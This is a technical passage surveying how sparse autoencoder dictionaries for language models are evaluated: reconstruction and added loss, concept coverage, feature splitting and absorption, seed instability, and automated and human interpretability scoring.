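Chen and colleagues inserted several Llama Scope dictionaries at once into Llama-3.1 8B. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 50 active on each token. The model's total loss was 3.55 nats with three dictionaries, almost 10 with five, and 7.83 with seven. A loss of almost 10 is worse than a model would get by ignoring the context and predicting every token from its overall frequency. The five dictionaries probably raised the loss more than the seven because the two sets covered different layers.

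Light retraining of the subject model reversed much of the increase in loss, bringing the loss down to 2.45 nats with three dictionaries and 2.78 with seven. But the researcher is then studying a modified model. Other researchers have left the model unchanged and added each layer's reconstruction error back as a separate term. This preserves the predictions but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

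The 10% figure for GPT-4 is a favourable case because it comes from one dictionary at one layer. We can't infer from it how well a full set of dictionaries would reproduce the model.

### When squared error and added loss disagree

Squared error and added loss usually rise and fall together when researchers change only the dictionary's size. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two when they held the number of active latents fixed. In that setting, researchers can use a forecast of squared error to forecast added loss.

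The relationship between squared error and added loss depends on the training method and the part of the model. At the same squared error, TopK dictionaries had lower added loss than other designs. When Gao and colleagues activated many more latents at test time than in training, squared error became much worse while added loss changed less. Lieberum and colleagues trained a collection of dictionaries with more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. They found roughly comparable squared error in the residual stream and in the outputs of individual components, but consistently higher added loss in the residual stream. They conjecture that this is because each component contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output does limited harm.

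The measures can also diverge as the subject model grows. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a 2026 research log, compared dictionaries with eight active latents in the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Explained variance was higher in the larger model (96% versus 81%), but the copy also raised the loss more (77% versus 66%). The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance, so the squared error was nearly four times as large even though a smaller share of the variance was unexplained. Nearly all of the larger model's variance lay along a single direction. A dictionary that captures this direction gets a high explained variance even if it misses weaker directions that matter for prediction.

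This comparison of model sizes is weak evidence because the confidence intervals overlap and each dictionary was trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, the order reversed, and the copy raised the loss by 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger. The effect of extra training is clearer. Training the smaller model's eight-latent dictionary on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million cut the rise in loss from 66% to 33%. Explained variance went only from 81% to 86%, so using it as the sole measure would have understated the benefit of the additional compute.

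Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, deliberately produced a much larger disagreement. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's output probabilities, with no loss term for reconstructing the activation. At the same sparsity, these dictionaries added less than 45% as much prediction loss as ordinary ones. To keep the added loss to about 0.145 nats, they needed 28 active latents per token, while an ordinary dictionary needed 69. Using more compute to train ordinary dictionaries, either by widening them from 46,080 to 76,800 latents or by doubling the training data, did not noticeably narrow the gap.

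But the new dictionaries reproduced the activations at later layers much less accurately, so the model was making similar predictions through different internal states. Braun and colleagues warn that a copy might rely on a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for another purpose or not at all. The dictionary would then help explain a computation that the original model does not perform. Braun and colleagues reduced this risk and kept most of the gain by also penalising differences at the later layers.

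Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a way to lower the added loss that takes less compute. He trained dictionaries in the ordinary way and switched to an objective combining squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. This cut the added loss by 20–50%. A rank-two change to the autoencoder's weights achieved more than half of the benefit. Much of the added loss therefore seems to come from a simple error that can be corrected without learning any new concepts. On SAEBench, some dictionaries became better at isolating known concepts and editing single facts, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

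### A necessary condition

Despite these problems, added loss can rule out a dictionary as a full explanation of a model's behaviour. If the model can no longer predict text from the dictionary's copies, the dictionary has omitted or distorted something the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat measuring the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging a dictionary.

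The acceptable added loss depends on the claim. Researchers found a latent for internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet and could confirm its effect by forcing it on, even though the dictionary was incomplete. A claim that a model has no concept of deceiving its users needs a far more complete dictionary, because the concept could be in what the dictionary leaves out.

A good score is weak evidence of understanding, since the model's own neurons, used as a dictionary, reproduce every activation exactly and add no loss. In SAEBench, wider sparse dictionaries generally recover more loss, but Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with frozen random directions do only modestly worse than trained ones. Dictionaries with similar scores can also contain very different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained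 on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was only modestly lower than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 50 million. Yet for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a latent in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

Gao and colleagues tried to make the test depend on explanations as well. For each latent in their GPT-2 small dictionaries, they generated a list of token patterns that should activate it. They used these patterns to predict how strongly each latent would activate, rebuilt the model's activations from the predictions, and measured the model's loss. In this test, a wrong explanation raises the loss, as an incomplete dictionary does. The explanations accounted for more of GPT-2 small's performance than statistics on pairs of adjacent tokens did, and wider dictionaries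 with fewer active latents did better.

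## How many concepts a wider dictionary captures

Reconstruction error and added loss barely change when a dictionary omits a rare concept, so researchers have also checked for concepts one at a time. They list concepts that are clearly represented in the model, such as the chemical elements, and measure the dictionary's coverage, which is the share of those concepts for which it has a latent. Coverage is the closest proxy to a count of things learned. But the number of latents would equal the number of concepts only if each latent matched exactly one concept and no two latents matched the same one.

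### Searching for known concepts

Templeton and colleagues measured the coverage of three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude labeled each latent based on the texts on which it fired. A person then judged whether any of the labels gave the concept as the latent's main subject. A label about mid-twentieth-century physicists such as Feynman would not have counted, but one about those physicists and "especially" Feynman would have narrowly qualified.

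Wider dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the widest, with 34 million latents, had large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in that dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it occurs in text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements usually did not. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. The chance that a concept had a latent rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% at a similar frequency in all four categories.

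This threshold frequency was always slightly lower than one divided by the number of live latents, those that ever fire. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents in the three dictionaries were dead, leaving roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live. The widest dictionary therefore had an even chance of covering a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens. It had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but its threshold was only about 11 times lower because many of the extra latents were dead.

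The three curves nearly coincided once the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents. If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues add that if learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so compute would grow roughly as the square of that number.

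This is the clearest relationship anyone has found between the size of a dictionary and what it contains, but it comes from nouns whose occurrences are easy to count. "Planning to deceive the user" has no one-word name to search for in a body of text, so nobody can say which side of the threshold that concept falls on. The dictionaries' training text also closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment cannot show whether a rare concept lacks a latent because the dictionary was trained on too few examples of it or because Claude was.

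A dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may be represented this way, and a search for individual borough latents would miss them.

### Feature splitting

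Measuring coverage of a list reveals little about the millions of latents that match nothing on it. Some of these latents divide up a concept that a narrower dictionary already had, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for its letters, its digits and ordinary text encoded in it.

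Other latents in a wider dictionary are new. For example, the two wider Claude dictionaries contain a group of latents about earthquakes, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents in the narrowest dictionary.

Splitting can be useful, since someone studying how a model handles San Francisco may prefer eleven specific latents to a general one. But it makes the number of latents a poor count of concepts, because a dictionary can grow elevenfold in one area without covering anything new. To measure what a wider dictionary adds, researchers need to know what proportion of its latents cover something new.

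### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask estimated this proportion by moving latents from one dictionary to another. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 latents to 98,304. They then added latents one at a time from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if a latent carries new information and rise if it repeats existing information, because the stitched dictionary then adds the same component twice.

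Whether adding a latent lowered or raised the error depended on how closely its direction matched any direction already in the narrower dictionary. Cosine similarity measures this match, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had a similarity of at most 0.7 to every direction in the narrower dictionary, and 628 of those lowered the error. Of the other 879, 598 raised it.

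One of the new latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the narrower dictionary concern suggesting and reporting, certainty, and protection, and none has a similarity above 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the narrower dictionary's error rises by 0.59, about twice the rise in the wider dictionary's error.

By this test, 43% of the wider dictionary's latents were new. In their summary, Bussmann and Leask give a figure of about 35% for larger dictionaries in general. Adding all 657 new latents to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The wider dictionary's error was 18% lower than the narrower one's original error, so roughly half of the gain from doubling the width came from new information. The rest came from finer versions of existing latents, which also let the dictionary describe the same activation with fewer latents.

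They also built a combined dictionary by going through the dictionaries from narrowest to widest and adding only latents whose similarity to everything already included was below 0.7. The seven dictionaries with up to 49,152 latents contain 97,536 latents in total, and the combined one kept 40,214 of them. After further training of its directions, it had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304 latents. However, the comparison favors the combined dictionary, because combined dictionaries activate many more latents per token (110 against 44 in a smaller example).

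The percentages depend on a cutoff that Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. Nearly a third of the latents above the cutoff also lowered the error. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to Gemma 2 2B, using a cutoff of 0.4. There is good evidence that both kinds of latent exist, but not for the exact split between them.

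### Latents that combine concepts

The larger study also found latents in wide dictionaries that resembled several latents in a narrower one. Splitting cannot explain these latents, because it turns one latent into several. Leask and colleagues concluded that the wide dictionaries had merged concepts.

Because training rewards sparsity, a wider dictionary can add latents for combinations of concepts the model already has. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination and describe the same blue square with only one. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the model has only six concepts. With twenty colours and twenty shapes, there would be 40 concepts but 400 combinations.

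Leask and colleagues looked for such merging in GPT-2 small by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked that latent's label from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width.

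The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is incomplete. It still weakens the case that a large enough dictionary would capture the model's true list of concepts. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. Because narrow dictionaries are incomplete and wide ones contain latents that can be divided, they conclude that no single width gives a canonical list, and they advise researchers to try several widths for each task.

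Their widest dictionary was less than 1/300 the width of Anthropic's, and they studied only two small models. But the sparsity objective rewards merging concepts, and it still applies in larger dictionaries.

### Feature absorption

A concept's latent can also fail to activate in some places where the concept occurs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this by studying spelling, where the correct answer is always known. They looked for the latents that represent a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the whole activation.

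One Gemma Scope dictionary, with 16,000 latents at layer 3, has a latent that seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Another latent, which fires on variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction has a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of that concept to the activation.

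Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction. Switching off the latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when they removed that component first. They called this feature absorption because, for that word, the specific latent represents the first letter in place of the general "starts with S" latent.

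The cause is again the reward for sparsity. Every occurrence of "short" is also a word starting with S, so representing the two concepts separately takes two latents. If their directions are at right angles and each has length one, firing both at strength 1 gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between them can produce the same sum at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is equally good, so the single latent has a lower training loss.

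Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts and a dictionary of four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. They then made one concept, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of that concept's occurrences, even though the dictionary had as many latents as there were concepts.

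They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They consider their measure conservative because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

Absorption differs from ordinary splitting. In another dictionary, the latent for words beginning with L had split into one for capitals and one for lower case, and a person who finds both can use them together. With absorption, the exceptions can't be predicted from the label. A person checking coverage with a single phrase would record "starts with S" as found and would have no reason to test "short". Similarly, a latent for deception could fail to activate on one kind of fraud because a more specific latent activates instead.

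### Concepts that soak up latents

All of this assumes that a concept is a single direction, present to varying degrees, but some concepts seem to have more structure. Language models represent the days of the week roughly as points around a circle, in order. Researchers call such a curved arrangement a feature manifold. A dictionary can cover it with a few latents that together span the space containing the curve, or with many latents that each cover a small stretch of it.

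Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to a count of concepts. They treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among concepts. If concept i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

L = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where Lᵢ is the loss on that concept when it is present and N is the number of latents in the dictionary. If every concept is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and further latents for the same concept are useless. The best dictionary then covers the N most frequent concepts, which fits the frequency pattern in Claude.

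The outcome changes if a curved concept keeps benefiting from more latents. Suppose its loss falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it, and the concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens. The next latent then lowers the total loss by about pβn^(−β−1). If the concept occurs on one token in a hundred, β = 0.05, and it already has 1,000 latents, one more lowers the loss by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. A first latent for a simple concept of equal strength lowers the loss by less than that if the simple concept occurs less than once in about 2.8 million tokens, so minimizing the loss favors adding a 1,001st latent for the common concept instead.

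Michaud and colleagues also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^(−(1+α)). The number of concepts captured then grows in proportion to N when α is smaller than β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents capture only five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most frequent concept was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured just 3 million concepts, and nearly all its latents went to the curved one.

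Reconstruction error would give no warning of this, because it continues to fall as a power law in either regime.

It is still unclear whether real dictionaries are in the harmful regime. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents. Autoencoders trained on points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the error was still falling at 10,000 latents. They inferred an α between 0.5 and 0.7 from how quickly firing frequency falls from common to rare latents in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. That looks mistaken, because the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1+α) in their formula. α would then be negative, which is not valid in the model. Another guess, based on the scaling laws of language models, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34, but they describe it as highly speculative.

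Two other findings by Michaud and colleagues suggest that the problem may be mild. When the artificial concepts varied in strength as well as position, as some do in real models, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime. They also reasoned that thousands of latents crowded onto one curve would point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours. But they found at most 10 to 100 latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and those neighbours were dead in the one dictionary they examined closely.

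A milder form of the effect does occur. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied days, years, colours, temperatures and other graded concepts in Llama-3.1 8B, using five autoencoder designs. On average, the autoencoders spread each concept over considerably more latents than it has dimensions. Most of them had some latents that respond to the final digit of a year, and so fire on every tenth year, and others that respond to the decade. No single latent stands for the year, and someone reading any one latent's label would have little reason to suspect that the model has an ordered timeline.

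Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose treating groups of latents as the units of interpretation. Their method finds these groups by checking which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other. It recovered temperature and colour without those concepts being specified in advance, and found a group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They warn that the method is unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things. Counting groups may still be a better way to count concepts than counting latents, since a dictionary with twenty latents for the calendar has not learned twenty times as much as one with a single group.

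### Training again with a different seed

A wider dictionary should keep the concepts that a narrower one found. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary, took 22 safety-relevant latents from the million-latent Claude dictionary and looked for related ones in the 34-million-latent dictionary. It found matches for only 7 of them. The sample is small and the matching was one reader's judgement, but a safety team would want to know why so many had no match.

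What a dictionary captures may depend partly on chance, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much those weights matter. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Next, they paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

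Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, compared with 42% for dictionaries of 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

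This is a serious problem for counting concepts. If every latent were a concept, the two Llama dictionaries together would contain about 223,000 concepts, 70% more than either one alone, and a third run would add more. The overlap also fell as dictionaries became wider, although longer training raised it. If a laboratory reports a million concepts from one run, some of them appear only because of the random weights that run started with.

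Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would have had no match. Some latents must therefore reappear in nearly every run, while others almost never do.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in three-quarters of the runs. That is much higher than the 30% for Llama, but the dictionaries were an eighth as wide, the model was far smaller, and the test compared only the decoder directions.

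The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable latents four times as large because unstable ones fire less often. Switching off the unstable latents slightly changed the reconstruction and modestly raised prediction loss, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage. Labels for unstable latents more often described word fragments, while labels for stable ones more often described phrases and broader meanings. These results are reassuring about the average latent, but not about latents for rare and dangerous concepts.

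Together, the unstable latents from one run spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so the runs may have divided the same region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 directions outside the plane almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation for curved concepts, which a dictionary can divide in many equally good ways.

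If some concepts have several equally good decompositions, more data will not remove all of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a dictionary trained on a fraction of the data will eventually match one trained on all of it. One condition is that the best dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its latents, and such concepts break it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

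The choice of autoencoder can improve consistency. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, dictionaries with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK dictionaries at comparable sparsity. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should prioritize consistency and report it routinely. With suitable design choices, they reached a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. This score is the average similarity between paired latents, while Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the share of pairs that pass a strict test, so the two results do not contradict each other.

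Counting only the latents that reappear across runs would give a more defensible number than counting all latents. Unlike many measures, it also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still received high interpretability scores. The check multiplies the training compute by the number of runs, and it cannot detect every fault described above. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short" could reappear in every run.

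## Interpretability scores from machines and people

A person can read the texts on which a latent fires and judge whether they share a theme, but nobody can do that for 16 million latents. Researchers usually give the job to a language model and report its success rate as an automated interpretability score. Latents can score well even when the subject model has learned nothing, so the score is easy to overinterpret.

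### How a language model scores a label

The method comes from a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and released the software.

They first run the subject model on 10 million tokens of ordinary text and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and mark where and how strongly it fires. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short label. A judge, usually the same model, then gets only the label and 200 different excerpts, and predicts whether the latent fires in each. It fires in half of them. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing earns about 0.5.

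In a test called detection, the judge decides whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on them. The OpenAI project used a more demanding test, simulation, in which the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama costs about $680 by fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation. At those rates, scoring a dictionary of 16 million latents would cost about $110,000 by fuzzing and up to $3 million by simulation.

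The scores are informative. When people rated 81 labels against the texts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 for the latents of a trained dictionary, 0.55 for those of an untrained dictionary, and 0.51 for random labels, so the judge evidently does not give high scores to everything.

### How a vague or wrong label passes

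One of the 131,000 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". The labelling model described it as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. In the fuzzing test, the judge correctly accepts an excerpt with "is" marked because "is" links a subject to something. In excerpts where the latent does not fire, the marks fall on arbitrary tokens. Few of these are linking verbs, so the judge correctly rejects most of these excerpts, and the label scores 0.90.

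The same label scores 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Without the marks, the judge has to decide from the whole excerpt, and linking verbs are common in English. It accepted a sentence ending "is better in the long run", on which the latent does not fire, and rejected excerpts on which it does. Both firing examples from Paulo and colleagues contain "this is", so the latent may respond to that phrase or to something narrower, but the label doesn't indicate this.

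Even a wrong label can score well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show a latent that fires on surnames beginning with "Kre", such as Kreikas and Kreber. Its label describes words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or return, yet the label scores 0.96. Presumably the judge accepted the marked fragments because they contain "re", which few random tokens do.

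Both labels pass because the silent excerpts are too easy to reject. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so a random excerpt rarely contains anything like the right token. Paulo and colleagues warn that the problem will get worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become rarer and more specific. The eleven San Francisco latents in the widest Claude dictionary could probably all pass with the label "San Francisco", although nobody could use it to tell which of the eleven would fire. One remedy is to draw the silent excerpts from texts that activate similar latents.

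Using equal numbers of firing and silent excerpts also makes the label look better than it is. Suppose a latent fires in one excerpt in a thousand and the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Among 10,000 ordinary excerpts, the judge correctly flags 9 of the 10 in which the latent fires and wrongly flags 999 others. Fewer than 1% of its positive predictions are correct, but the label still scores 0.90 on the balanced test.

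Low scores can mislead too. In a late layer of Pythia-6.9B, one latent fires on parts of the company name Procter & Gamble in all five examples shown. The labelling model described them as short fragments of words, and that label scored only 0.71. A better label would have raised the score without any change to the dictionary, so a rise in scores from one year to the next may reflect better labelling models.

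### Dictionaries of random language models

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score requires a subject model that has learned anything. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third was the model before its first training step.

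They also added a control on which the method should fail. They kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the model could not tell which token it was reading.

The judge scored 100 latents from each dictionary by fuzzing. The control's scores were close to chance. The randomised models' scores were much closer to the trained model's, and at 6.9 billion parameters the two overlapped. The gap was larger in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The test therefore became worse at detecting learning as the subject models grew.

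Scores also rose with model size for every version except the control. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activation had entries, so larger models had wider dictionaries. Heap and colleagues suggest that more specific latents are easier to label. Paulo and colleagues also found higher scores in wider dictionaries. But if scores rise with size in random models too, the rise alone is not evidence that a wider dictionary captures more of what the model learned.

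A random model can produce labelable latents because it inherits structure from the text. Each token starts as a fixed vector, even if the vector is random, and the random layers transform it in the same way each time. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of directions,

x = Dz + noise

where z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

This is another sum with the same sparse z, but with directions WD instead of D, so a dictionary can still find latents for individual tokens after a random layer. In small experiments, random networks also made unstructured inputs easier to describe with few latents. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

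For example, in one randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, a latent halfway through the network fires on the word "record". Its label describes that word and scores 0.97. The label is correct, but it describes the input text and nothing the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. In randomised models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, and those that responded to many tended to have poor labels. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, and some latents combined a wide spread with a high score. One such latent fires on many different numbers in European street addresses and scores 0.96. Neither the spread nor the score is enough alone, since the control's latents also had a wide spread, but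 a latent that fires on many different tokens and still has an accurate label is better evidence of learning.

Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where the useful concepts are known and dictionaries recovered considerably more of them from trained models than from random ones. They do not conclude that dictionaries of trained models lack meaningful features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

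Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained subject model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. They had noticed that dictionaries reach most of their final reconstruction quality early in training. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most latents' directions had barely moved from their random starting points. This suggested that a dictionary might score well without learning good directions.

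They built three kinds of restricted dictionary. The first has frozen directions, so training can change when a latent fires but not what it adds to the copy. The second has nearly frozen directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The third has a frozen encoder, so the pattern each latent responds to is random, and training can adjust only its threshold and direction. The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents and an average of 160 active per token.

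| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen directions | Nearly frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the study's main comparison, random dictionaries nearly match trained ones on everything, but the comparison uses the best restricted dictionary for each measure. The 0.69 on probing comes from frozen directions and the 0.73 on editing from nearly frozen ones. No single restricted dictionary came close to the trained ones on both reconstruction and all the other tests. On added loss, the nearly frozen dictionaries matched fully trained ones of an older design, while the other two restricted kinds did modestly worse.

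The nearly frozen dictionaries had label scores within about 0.03 of the trained score of 0.90. But a label score depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and these dictionaries had fully trainable encoders. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline, and with it only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Label scores distinguish a trained firing pattern from a random one, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the latent's direction is right.

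A "nearly frozen" latent can also learn more than it seems. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent could stay within the limit and still point substantially towards a real concept. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score to 0.64, both still not far below the trained scores.

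The editing test's score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, both trained and restricted dictionaries scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One of the Llama dictionaries explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The similar scores of trained and random dictionaries in those layers mostly show that neither could make the edits.

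Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and compared trained and restricted dictionaries 30 times on each measure. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on single-latent probing and 20 on editing. With only three seeds, a gap that misses significance may still be real. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder also train all three restricted versions and report the gap on each measure. This would also help in studies of scaling, because a gap that widens with compute is better evidence of increased understanding than a rising score.

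### People as judges

Human judges avoid some of a language model's quirks but cost far more. In a large study of vision models, people did much the same task as an automated judge.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units (single neurons or channels) from nine image-recognition networks. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people recruited online.

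For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then saw two new images and chose the one that would activate the unit more. The interpretability score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average. Thirty people judged each unit, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed practice trials or check questions with obvious answers.

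The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. People scored about 80% on every network when the examples were natural photographs. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

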